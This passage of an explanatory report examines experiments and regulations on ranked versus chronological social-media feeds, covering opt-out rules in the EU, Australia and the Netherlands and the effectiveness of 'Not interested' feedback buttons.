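Guess and colleagues assigned people at random, so their study still measured the difference between a chronological feed and the ranked feed Facebook was using in those months. The emergency changes make it uncertain whether that ranked feed was typical. This matters most for the results about content, since a company that fears unrest will presumably act first on the content it thinks most dangerous. It matters less for the fall in time spent, unless the changes made the ranked feed much duller or much more absorbing than usual, which nobody has shown.

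Meta was also involved in the research. Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the collaboration as its rapporteur, concluded that the company had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence, though Iyer notes that Wagner also called the studies rigorous and transparent. Researchers can work independently more easily on a service where users can change the feed themselves.

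### X in 2023

In 2023, X users could switch between the ranked "For You" timeline and the chronological "Following" timeline. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could therefore run an experiment without asking the company, by paying users to stay on one or the other (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

The survey firm YouGov approached 13,265 people from its American panel and screened out those who used X less than several times a month. In the end, 4,965 participants answered a survey both before and after the experiment. At the start, 76% of them used the ranked feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned half to the ranked feed and half to the chronological feed for an average of seven weeks between July and September 2023. Some people therefore kept the feed they already used, while others were asked to switch in one direction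 or the other. This let Gauthier and colleagues measure the effect of turning ranking on as well as off, whereas Guess and colleagues had tested only turning it off.

Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for the final survey, and received two reminders during the study. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their setting, 89% were on the assigned feed, and 85% of the full sample said they had kept to it always or most of the time. The main results are intention-to-treat effects, and the results for people who complied were very similar. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than people who did not (22.7% against 20.9%), but the difference may be due to chance.

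The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| | Chronological users moved to the ranked feed | Ranked-feed users moved to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
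| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

If engagement follows a bell curve, an effect of +0.14 moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, and −0.06 moves them to about the 48th. These shifts are small, and they are based on survey answers, not X's records. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those the researchers moved to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

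That result is hard to reconcile with the view that engagement is a sign of approval. The ranked feed was the default on X, so people using the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. Yet they kept up their use of X better when they were paid to switch back to the ranked feed.

Switching users from algorithmic to chronological feeds had much less effect on X than on Facebook and Instagram, where time spent fell substantially. The difference may be partly due to measurement, since Guess and colleagues used the services' own records, while self-reports can miss small changes in people's habits. It may also be partly due to how people use X, since most of the posts in Wang and colleagues' recordings came from outside both timelines.

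Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing from switching feeds in either direction, using an index based on questions about satisfaction with life. This null result is fairly precise for people who moved to the chronological feed. Based on a calculation from the published statistics, a change of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in that group is unlikely. An effect of about 0.1 remains possible for the smaller group who moved the other way. However, few people would expect the order of posts on X to affect their satisfaction with life, and someone can detest a feed without being any less happy with their marriage or job.

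### Why switching back did not undo the ranked feed

The clearest asymmetry concerned politics. Seven weeks of the ranked feed moved former chronological users towards conservative positions, for instance on which policies mattered most and on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, while seven weeks of the chronological feed did not move the others back. (The asymmetry in engagement is less certain. The plausible range for the gain is 0.03 to 0.25, and for the reverse switch it runs from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.01, so the loss and the gain could be the same size.)

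Gauthier and colleagues trace the political asymmetry to the accounts people follow. On X in 2023, the ranked feed favoured conservative posts and political activists. Some of the people the researchers moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one began to follow accounts it showed them. By the end, 11.7% of the people who were moved followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers calculated that a chronological feed would have shown the first group 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed the second.

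People who start on the ranked feed have usually already followed accounts because of it, perhaps over several years. When they switch ranking off, they stop seeing strangers' posts but still follow all of those accounts.

The user in the earlier example followed 190 friends and 10 publishers that each posted 30 times a day. If the ranked feed had introduced this user to five of those publishers, the five would supply 150 of the 395 daily posts in a chronological feed, or 38%. A ranked feed might have shown only their two or three most popular posts. The user could therefore see more posts from accounts the algorithm suggested after turning it off. Someone who switched out of irritation with those suggestions could reasonably conclude that the chronological option is a sham. To get rid of them, the user would have to unfollow the accounts one at a time.

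The evidence for this mechanism is good but incomplete. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers look up whom they followed. The rise from 8.0% to 11.7% is about one extra person in 27 following a conservative account, so following is unlikely to fully explain the change in opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge another possible explanation. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may have reacted differently to ranking because they already differed from the other users. They were slightly older (51.6 years against 50.1) and more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). Adjusting for such differences did not change the results. But the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, and their example is "desire for control", the trait that matters for a study of user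 hostility.

### Facebook's leaked tests

Facebook had tried switching off its own ranking some years earlier. This became public through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took to Congress and the press in 2021. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) describes one of the tests, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes that report at length.

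According to the leaked report, a Facebook researcher switched off nearly all of the ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Engagement dropped significantly. These users spent more time scrolling, apparently in search of something interesting, and hid 50% more posts. Because they scrolled further, they saw more advertisements, and Facebook made more money.

Facebook kept its ranked feed even though turning ranking off had raised revenue in the short run. This is surprising because protesters against ranked feeds often say that companies impose them for profit. But as Techdirt points out, people who are annoyed for long enough may leave, and the company would then lose the revenue from them. Facebook could therefore have kept the ranking to protect its profit in later years.

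Techdirt's summary, that people hated the unranked feed, goes further than the evidence. The extracts mention no survey, so the claim is based on how many posts people hid. If people scrolled past 50% more posts and hid them at the same rate as before, they would hide 50% more without disliking the average post any more. Scrolling probably increased by less than that, so some of the rise in hiding does seem to reflect displeasure, but how much is unclear.

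Most people who ask for a chronological feed have in mind posts from accounts they follow. With the ranking off, however, users saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented on them, and many more posts from Facebook groups. The researcher remarked that Facebook normally pushed such page posts far down the feed because users constantly complained about them. At least some of the annoyance therefore came from strangers' posts, which a feed of followed accounts would leave out.

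The results of the leaked test and the 2020 experiment also seem to conflict, since people scrolled for longer in the first and spent less time on Facebook in the second. The difference in content may explain this. Or people may search harder for interesting posts at first and later give up, in which case a short test would show more time spent and a three-month test less, while both would show fewer likes and comments.

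*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a second leaked document in detail, a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?". The employee who wrote it answered "Probably", called the evidence for ranking extensive and nearly universal, and reported that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever the company disabled it. But the employee also thought that ranking had damaged friendship on the site. In a chronological feed, users have a reason not to add dull acquaintances, because their posts will take up space. A good ranking algorithm hides those posts, so users add anyone they "might conceivably care about". They then share less about their own lives because their audience is so large and loosely connected. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

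This argument fits what Gauthier and colleagues found on X five years later. In both accounts, ranking changes whom people connect with, and a list of connections made under ranking is a poor basis for a feed without it. So when a company or researcher turns ranking off for a few weeks and people use the service less, part of the drop comes from the list users built under ranking. Someone who had always used a chronological feed would have been pickier about whom to add, and someone who switched permanently would have a reason to prune their list. It is unclear whether many people would do so. The Facebook users Eslami and colleagues interviewed readily moved friends between levels of visibility, but they had a researcher beside them and a tool made for the purpose.

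Press coverage of the leaked experiments drew a stronger conclusion. ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021) says that Facebook's formula predicts better than users do which posts they want to see. That follows only if people want to see what they click on, and the leaked results almost all measure clicks, time spent and posts hidden. The documents are also a selection, but they are useful because employees wrote them for other employees rather than to persuade the public.

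### Paid switching and free choice

Most people who dislike ranked feeds will never be in an experiment. They will find or read about a chronological setting and try it, and the experiments are an uncertain guide to how that turns out.

Averages can hide opposite reactions. If a quarter of the people on a ranked feed want a chronological one and the rest would rather keep what they have, switching everyone could raise satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations in the first group and lower it by 0.1 in the second, for an average effect of zero. A company could take that as proof that the choice of feed doesn't matter to people, when it matters to all of them. Gauthier and colleagues say that their sample was too small to test reliably for differences of this kind.

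Paying participants probably also makes the chronological feed look worse in the experiments than it is for people who are free to leave it. Someone who tries the feed outside an experiment and finds it dull will switch back the same evening, but a participant with $2.50 at stake may put up with it for seven weeks, and their boredom counts toward the average result.

The choice of participants may also have affected the 2020 results. The sample consisted of people who used Facebook heavily, and in YouGov's poll the heaviest users lean towards ranked feeds. In the X experiment, however, people who had chosen the chronological feed used X slightly more often than those on the ranked feed. Both findings can be true, because YouGov asked about social media in general, where heavy use may largely mean hours of recommended videos, while the most frequent users of X include many who are there for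 the news and know where to find the settings.

People who turn off ranking themselves have the experience of choosing their feed, which matters if their complaint was a lack of control. Participants in an experiment are assigned a feed, and they may even lose some control because they have agreed not to change the setting. This may be why Wang and colleagues' participants were less satisfied in the weeks when they could not switch timelines, though the order of the weeks could also explain it.

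The experiments are more useful to a government considering making chronological feeds the default, because a new default also reaches people who never asked for it. They suggest that such a rule would reduce use, by a lot on Facebook and Instagram and by little or nothing on X, and would not make people noticeably less polarised within a few months. They are still only a loose guide, because nobody would be paid to stay under a new default, and many of the people who miss the ranked feed would presumably switch back in the first week. A rule that applied to everyone at once would also change what people write, which no experiment on a few thousand volunteers can reproduce.

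### Questions the researchers did not ask

Neither research team measured hostility to the recommender, or asked whether the chronological feed changed how much participants trusted or resented the platform. Guess and colleagues asked about politics and tracked behaviour, while Gauthier and colleagues asked about politics, use of X and satisfaction with life. The experiments therefore support fairly firm conclusions about use and political attitudes, but hardly any about whether chronological feeds, the most popular remedy, make people dislike their feeds less.

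Asking a general question at the end might not have been enough to detect any effects. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* describes another internal Facebook study, with a larger sample than the 2020 experiments, in which big changes to the ranking affected neither people's wellbeing nor how meaningful they found their time on Facebook. The Facebook researchers concluded that "we probably can't rely on summative sentiment surveys for future work", meaning surveys that ask for an overall verdict, such as how satisfied someone is with Facebook or with life. They recommended asking about specific experiences with content instead, such as whether people had recently come across something that upset them. Other researchers similarly found that giving up Facebook for a month changed the experiences people reported but not their attitudes to other people.

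Results can depend a good deal on how the question is asked. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues asked about individual posts and found that ranked ones left readers angrier. A few months later, Gauthier and colleagues asked users of the same service about their lives as a whole and found no difference. Both results may be right, because small irritations can be frequent and real without changing how people rate their lives. Much of the hostility to recommender systems seems to consist of such irritations.

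What participants did after the study could also have shown which feed they preferred. Once Gauthier and colleagues had collected the final survey, nobody was paying participants to use a particular timeline, and they could switch between the two on X with one tap. Some of those who had been paid to use the chronological feed for seven weeks will have gone back to the ranked one immediately, and others may have stayed. The proportion who stayed would have been a better measure of how much they liked the chronological feed than their use of X during the seven weeks, when the study assigned their feed.

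## Opting out of personalised recommendations

Outside experiments, people have to find a different feed themselves. X makes this fairly easy, though only 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using its chronological feed when the study began. Meta made it harder. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group that sued the company, Meta hid its non-profiling feed behind a logo, and users who found it had to choose it again the next time they opened the app.

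The number of people who leave a ranked feed depends partly on its designers. They decide where to put the opt-out switch, what it turns off, how long the choice lasts, whether to ask people what they want, and which feed to show those who never answer.

### What an opt-out turns off

A service can switch off personalisation and still fill the feed with posts from strangers. In August 2023, TikTok announced that European users would be able to turn off personalisation, and said their For You feed would then show videos popular locally and around the world.

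Turning off recommended accounts removes posts from strangers, but the feed may still be personalised, as Facebook's News Feed was in 2015. Turning off either recommended accounts or personalisation does not by itself stop the service from recording what the person watches and likes.

Suppose someone going through a divorce has watched several videos about it, and the feed is now full of divorce lawyers. Switching off personalisation gets rid of most of them. Switching off recommended accounts gets rid of them all, but a friend's posts about her own divorce may still come first, because the user lingered on the last one. In both cases the service can keep its record of the user's interest in divorce and use it if the user switches the setting back on.

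In *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* (Wilkes, 2026), Dali Kaafar, who directs Macquarie University's Cyber Security Hub, objects that people can opt out of the feed but not out of being profiled. This matters most to people who are hostile because they feel the service is monitoring them. An opt-out may remove signs of the monitoring, such as an uncannily apt video, without stopping it.

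China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 1, 2022, go further than most in letting users opt out. A provider must offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. If the user turns them off, the provider must stop them immediately. Users can also select or delete the tags that the service uses to describe them, but if a user deletes the tag "divorce", the service has still recorded the activity that led to it.

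Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests. Article 27(3) also covers smaller platforms, except those run by the smallest companies. It requires platforms with several options to let users choose among them and switch at any time, using a control that is directly and easily accessible from the place where content is ranked. Neither article specifies which option a new user should start with.

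### A choice that did not last

Bits of Freedom and Meta disagreed about what "choose" means in these articles. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 that Meta would not let people set a non-profiled feed as their default. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the District Court of Amsterdam for an urgent order ahead of the Dutch parliamentary election of October 29, 2025.

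The court ruled on October 2. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), it reasoned that selecting the non-profiled feed is a deliberate act, and that users don't deliberately undo it by moving to another part of the app or closing it. The court held that making them choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue", infringes their autonomy and breaches Article 27(3).

Someone who opens Instagram eight times a day would have to opt out of the ranked feed 56 times a week. If they forget or can't be bothered one time in four, they spend 14 of those visits on a feed they have rejected. Meta's records would show them repeatedly returning to the ranked feed, which an analyst could easily mistake for a preference.

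The court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice when they moved around the apps or reopened them. It also told Meta to make the switch easy to reach on the Instagram home page for Android, on Facebook's home page and in both services' Reels sections, which show short videos. The court took the comments section as its model, because users could already pick "For you" or "Latest" directly there. Meta had two weeks to comply or face a penalty of €100,000 for each day it was late, up to €5 million.

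Meta replied that the work would take at least six to twelve months, and that in any case the order should lapse after the election. Fabbri thinks these arguments together show that the company did not intend to comply at all, which goes a little far because lawyers often argue in the alternative. But Meta's estimate was too long. It made the changes on January 6, 2026, just over three months after the ruling, though technical faults delayed them until mid-March for about 4% of users. The two-week deadline was also unrealistic, as the appeal judges implicitly accepted when they suspended the order until the end of 2025.

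By the appeal hearing, Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, though it said it would pursue the point in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), issued on March 10, upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach in 100 days at €100,000 a day. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

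The appeal judges rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint about a small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram's iPhone app. The group said users would not realise that the arrow led to the other feed, but the judges said it was a common symbol for a menu. Platforms in the Netherlands may therefore put the switch one tap away behind a familiar symbol, but they may not reset the user's choice.

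People who chose the non-profiled feed also lost direct access to features such as private messages. Bits of Freedom complained about this but attached no specific claim to it, and the appeal court disregarded the complaint. A platform could therefore comply fully with the order and still make its alternative feed irritating to use.

The order covers only users in the Netherlands, and Meta has asked the Dutch Supreme Court to overturn it. Meta also argues that the European Commission and other European-level regulators should decide the matter, not national courts. Fabbri considers this argument legally unsound but accepts that it raises an awkward question, since the Commission had issued no guidance of its own on what Article 27(3) requires.

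### People who never answer

An opt-out switch that is easy to find and keeps the user's setting helps people who already want to leave the ranked feed. Most users have probably never thought about leaving, and the default matters more for them.

In Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, a collection of comments by Australian experts, the communication lecturer Lisa Harrison cites a 2025 survey of 6,217 people in six countries. One in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if offered the chance, and another quarter did not know. Among 1,000 users with those views, 200 would want personalisation off, 250 would be undecided and 550 would want to keep it. The table uses invented assumptions about how people behave to show how many would end up without personalisation under four designs.

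| Design | Assumption | Users without personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| On by default, with a switch deep in the settings | One in ten of those who want it off find the switch | 20 |
| A question that everyone has to answer | The undecided split evenly | 325 |
| Off by default, with an easy switch | Everyone who wants personalisation turns it on | 450 |
| Off by default, with a switch deep in the settings | Half of those who want personalisation turn it on | 725 |

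The users' wishes are the same in every row. The 20 mostly reflects the design of the company's settings menu, so it is not good evidence that people love the feed. A campaigner who cited the 725 as evidence that people dislike it would be making the same mistake.

Meta's experience with other settings for teenagers suggests that an effect of this size is plausible. Instagram once had an optional reminder to take a break from scrolling. Very few teenagers used it, according to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, and in 2024 Meta turned it on by default for them. They could still swipe the reminder away, so the default guaranteed only that they saw it.

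Companies also have a financial reason to care about defaults. Platformer, a technology newsletter, describes evidence that state attorneys general brought against Meta over an experiment with hiding like counts on posts. They alleged that Meta estimated the change would reduce its advertising revenue by 1% and then declined to make hidden counts the default. Meta has long maintained that the experiment's results on mental health were inconclusive. If the allegation is right, Meta expected enough people to keep the default setting for the change to cost it significant revenue.

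### Australia's question to every user

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, 2026. Part of the Act puts into law a plan that the government calls "My Feed, My Way". *My feed, My Way*, a media release from the Prime Minister about the September draft, says that platforms will have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice between a default feed that includes personalised recommendations and one that shows the friends and creators they follow.

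Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, has announced a 12-month transition, which puts the start in late 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Rules still under consultation will decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. GeekRadar notes that choosing a feed of followed accounts doesn't determine the order of the posts or what data the service collects. A company that breaks the duty of care risks a penalty of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

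Because the user is choosing a default, the choice should still apply the next day. Australia's law is thus meant to settle in advance whether a user's choice must persist, which is the question Bits of Freedom took to court.

The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, and the campaign group Teach Us Consent had called for a stronger, opt-in model, under which a platform could not show anyone an algorithmic feed until that person had explicitly agreed to it. Asked about this before the draft came out, Wells, the Minister for Communications, said that she wanted to do what was "technically possible" and to leave the decision to users. The government then avoided the opt-in and opt-out labels, saying that platforms would have to provide "user empowerment tools" with both options, according to Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out*. Rintoul's *Social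 media laws* reported that Wells also said the algorithm would not be "opt-in" by default.

The bill passed after a deal with the Greens. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) describes the result as a mandatory option to turn algorithms off.

A pop-up question can work as an opt-in or an opt-out, depending on what happens to people who dismiss it. If existing users can swipe it away and keep the ranked feed, the law amounts to an opt-out with a reminder. If swiping it away leads to a feed of followed accounts, it is an opt-in. If the app won't open until they answer, there is no default. The rules could specify in one sentence what dismissing the question does, and this may affect more people than the rest of the plan.

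Supporters of opt-in argue that an opt-out puts the burden on the wrong people. Raffaele Ciriello, who lectures on business information systems at the University of Sydney, told Scimex that without a non-profiled default, the government would still be shifting responsibility for harm onto individuals. Amelie Burgess, a marketing lecturer at Adelaide University, said the people most vulnerable to harmful recommendations may be the least likely to notice them or change a setting. If she is right, an opt-out would protect these people least.

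The platforms' main objection is the one Adam Mosseri made for Instagram, that a feed without recommendations is a worse product. This objection is stronger against an opt-in rule, which would give that feed to people who never asked for it, than against an opt-out, which affects only people who choose it. The US government also objected to "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems" as rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements, in a comment on Australia's draft law quoted in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026). According to So and Smalley, the final law imposes neither.

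Some experts who want tighter regulation doubt that the switch will do much. Jean Burgess, a digital media professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks most users are unlikely to stick with a feed that doesn't engage them. Agata Stepnik, a researcher at the University of Sydney, notes that an all-or-nothing choice ignores people who would like a few recommendations among posts from accounts they follow. These objections also apply to an opt-in default, since people who find a feed dull without recommendations would switch them back on.

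### Feeds for American teenagers

In the United States, pressure for opt-outs has come mainly from concern about children. On August 26, Meta (2026) announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia, who had accused it of failing to protect teenagers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, puts the cost to Meta at $18 billion.

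One of the first results was a new Instagram setting for users aged 13 to 17. It lets them limit their home feed, Reels feed or both to posts from accounts they follow, newest first. A parent who supervises the account can also make this the default. As of December 4, the setting was available only to teenagers in the United States, according to *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026).

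The setting removes both strangers' posts and ranking, so it goes further than the EU's rule requires. But it is only an option, whereas the same agreement includes daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off and blocks on night-time use that apply by default. Teenagers keep the ranked feed unless they or their parents change the setting, and those who switch can still open the For You feed whenever they like.

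New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, require a parent to opt in before platforms can show a minor an "addictive feed", which roughly means a feed that selects posts using data about the user. New York's law does not take effect until 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules. NetChoice, a trade association that represents Meta and other platforms, challenged California's law in court on free speech grounds.

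Such laws are meant to reduce harm more than hostility. A 16-year-old who hates the personalised feed no longer has to look for a way to opt out, but one who likes it has lost control to a parent and might well come to resent the new feed.

| Rule | What it lets people turn off | Feed for those who do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 27 and 38 | Profiling | Platform's choice |
| China, 2022 rules | Targeting by personal characteristics, or recommendations altogether | Platform's choice |
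| Australia, 2026 Act | Recommended content in the default feed | Depends on the coming rules |
| Instagram's setting for US teenagers | Strangers' posts and ranking | Ranked, unless a parent changes it |
| New York and California, minors | Feeds based on the user's data | Not personalised, unless a parent consents |

### How many people opt out

Users of the largest platforms in the EU have had a right to a non-profiled feed since August 2023, but good figures on its use are hard to find. According to Fabbri, the European Commission issued a call for tender in August 2025 for outside experts to study how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to a non-profiled option. The Commission enforces the law but evidently lacked this information, which the platforms must have for their own services.

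Harrison told Scimex that European users who try the alternative feeds drift back to the old ones. She may be right, but she gives no source, and until 2026 an app that reset itself could have produced the same pattern even if nobody's preference had changed. The survey she cites measures what people say they would do. Saying yes to an interviewer takes no effort, whereas opting out means finding the switch and living with the result, so actual take-up is probably lower than one in five where users have to opt out themselves.

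Since January 2026, a Dutch court order has given Instagram users in the Netherlands an opt-out switch that is easier to reach and stays as they set it. The order does not cover users elsewhere in the EU, so comparing the Netherlands with Belgium, before and after the change, would show how much of the low take-up was due to the design. The 4% of users who kept the old version until March might be an even better comparison group. If Meta picked them at random, it accidentally ran a field experiment of about ten weeks on this question, but the comparison is much less informative if it picked them because their phones had faults.

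Even a reliable opt-out figure would need careful interpretation, because some people who leave recommendations on are content with them, while others don't know the option exists or tried it once and lost their messages. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control if they are really given it. The Dutch figures would be the first good evidence on that question, if Meta released them.

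### What Alibaba's customers lost

Opting out also has a drawback, which a large experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba measured. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if regulation prevented platforms from using personal data in recommendations. They stopped the algorithm that recommends products on the home page from using the personal data of 555,800 randomly chosen customers. The control group's recommendations continued to use personal data.

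Customers without personalised recommendations clicked on far fewer of the products they saw, browsed less, bought fewer items and spent less money. Their recommendations became more concentrated on a small number of products. Sellers of niche goods and the customers who stood to gain most from online shopping lost the most.

An invented shop illustrates why these results occur together. It has 100 visitors, 20 of them anglers, and can show each visitor one product. An angler who sees a fishing rod buys it 10% of the time, and other visitors never buy it. Any visitor who sees a phone charger buys it 3% of the time.

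| | Sales of rods | Sales of chargers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With personal data: rods to anglers, chargers to the rest | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Without personal data: rods to everyone | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Without personal data: chargers to everyone | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Without personal data, the shop cannot tell who the anglers are, so it does best by showing everyone a charger. Total sales fall by about a third. The charger seller sells more, the rod seller sells nothing, and only the anglers see a less useful page.

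The experiment is strong evidence about shopping because Sun and colleagues assigned customers at random and recorded real purchases. It is weaker evidence about people who opt out, because the researchers removed personalisation from customers who had not asked for this, and people who choose to leave might not miss it much. The fall in home-page sales may also overstate what customers went without, since those who knew what they wanted could still search for it.

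Purchases also do not show how customers felt about the recommendations. Someone who thinks a shop knows too much about them may be glad to see duller suggestions. Sun and colleagues measured how much personal data adds to sales, and lost sales are what a company would notice first.

On a social network, the loss from opting out probably depends on what replaces the recommendations. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit liked the chronological selection almost as much as the ranked one, probably because the accounts they had chosen to follow already reflected many of their interests. Alibaba's home page had no list of followed accounts to draw on once the personal data was removed. TikTok's non-personalised feed of popular videos is closer to that home page than to Twitter's chronological timeline, so people who opt out there and have never followed many accounts are likely to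 notice the difference more.

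## "Not interested" buttons and other negative feedback

Someone who likes most of a ranked feed but never wants to see another football joke would lose a lot by opting out. Platforms also offer buttons for rejecting particular recommendations. On YouTube, "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" are in a small menu on each recommendation, and "Dislike" is on the video's page. TikTok users can find "Not Interested" in the share menu or by long-pressing a video. Clicking one of these buttons is explicit negative feedback. Skipping a video after a second is implicit negative feedback, because the system has to infer that the person disliked it.

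### What one click does

When someone clicks "Not interested", the service logs the click. It may immediately remove the item from that person's feed, perhaps along with everything else from the same account. Engineers may also use the click as a training label, from which a model learns what the person rejects and changes its predictions for similar items.

Suppose the user in the earlier example hides several jokes about rival football clubs, and the model raises its estimate of the chance that they will hide Post A from 0.01 to 0.03. With a weight of −20 on hiding, A's score falls from 0.40 to 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.60 = 0. Post B, the heron photograph, still scores 0.21 and moves into first place. B overtakes A once the estimate passes 0.0195, about twice its original value.

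A service may get too few clicks on its negative feedback buttons to learn from, partly because many people don't know the buttons exist. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) surveyed American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% were unaware of "Not interested". Only 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel", while 94% knew about "Dislike".

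The company may also give rejections a small weight. If a hide counted for −2 instead of −20, the chance of a hide would have to reach about 18% before B ranked above A.

If a user clicks "Not interested" on a joke about football, a filter that removes only that post, or only the account that posted it, will let through the same joke from other accounts. A broader filter may remove posts the user wants, because the click doesn't show why the user rejected the joke. The user may be tired of football, or may like football and dislike mockery.

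Finally, later behaviour can cancel the click's effect. If the user lingers over the next few football jokes and the model raises its estimated chance of a reply to A from 0.05 to 0.09, A's score returns to 0.10 + 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.40, its value before the click.

### Training a model on dislikes

Wang, Halpern and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained a retrieval model (the model that gathers candidates for ranking) to learn from rejections. Their 2023 paper, *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, identifies the service only as "a short-form content platform serving billions of users", presumably YouTube. They explain that retrieval models mainly learn to predict what people will like, and that companies often leave rejections to the ranking step.

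Training adjusts a model to minimize a total penalty. For an item the user liked, the usual penalty is −log(p), where p is the model's probability of recommending that item. This penalty is large when p is small, so training raises p. Wang, Halpern and colleagues added a second penalty, −log(1 − p), for items the user rejected. It falls from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.01, so training lowers p but has little effect once p is small. A more obvious method, giving the first formula a negative weight, can make the corrections grow without limit as p approaches zero.

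They then tested three ways of using dislikes on live users, each against a model that ignored them.

| How the model used dislikes | Change in the rate of dislikes on the homepage |
|---|---|
| As information about the user, without training on them | −0.34% (not significant) |
| By leaving disliked items out of the user's history | −0.84% |
| As information about the user and as training labels | −2.44% |

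The full method reduced repeat dislikes of the same creator by 9.60%. That is a real improvement for a service of this size, but about nine in ten repeat dislikes remained. The ranking step already responded to dislikes in every version, so these figures measure only the added effect of the change to retrieval.

Simulations measured the retrieval model's response more directly. In each of 2,000 simulations, a user consumed 49 items and then spent a long time on a 50th, which the user disliked in one version but not in the other. After a dislike, the model trained on dislikes recommended 60.8% fewer items on the same subject and 64.1% fewer from the same creator. The model that received dislikes only as input reduced both by about 23%, and the model that ignored dislikes did not respond.

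The gain in enjoyment came from a separate test, in which Wang, Halpern and colleagues trained the model on skips. "Overall user enjoyment" rose by 0.40%, though they do not explain how they measured it. The number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%, which may be unwelcome to people who already resent the time they spend. In the test of dislikes on the service's full-screen feed, viewing that a model classed as unsatisfying fell by 0.35%, while satisfying viewing did not change. Skips probably had a larger effect because they are far more common.

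*Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) reports another test on a short-video service that also reduced dislikes and requests for fewer similar videos. Among people who rarely used the service, the number of active users was lower than in the comparison group at first, but gradually rose to more than 0.15% above it. A company that ended such a test early could wrongly conclude that learning from rejections drives people away.

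### Mozilla's experiment on YouTube

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, independently tested YouTube's buttons. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, used a browser extension that randomly assigned volunteers to six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. Depending on the group, pressing it sent YouTube a "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" message, removed the video from the person's watch history, or did nothing. The sixth group had no such button.

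Between December 2021 and June 2022, YouTube recommended about 568 million videos to the 22,722 participants. Only 6,147 of them rejected any videos. Together they rejected 30,314, an average of about five each, so there was less than one rejection for every 15,000 recommendations. Research assistants judged whether some of the later recommendations were too similar to the rejected video, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated this for the rest.

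Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations among the pairs that the assistants judged. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

The change on screen would be less noticeable than these percentages suggest. In the group whose button did nothing, about 2.3% of later recommendations resembled the rejected video. At that rate, someone whose homepage shows 30 videos would see about seven similar ones in ten visits. If the same reductions apply to all recommendations, "Don't recommend channel" would cut that to about four, and "Not interested" to about six, a difference few people would notice.

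The extra button had a clearer effect on how often people rejected videos. When Mozilla excluded the few people who gave the most feedback, volunteers with the one-click button sent 50 rejections for every 1,000 videos they watched, against 23 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The ratio was similar with everyone included, but rejection rates varied too much between people for the difference to be statistically significant.

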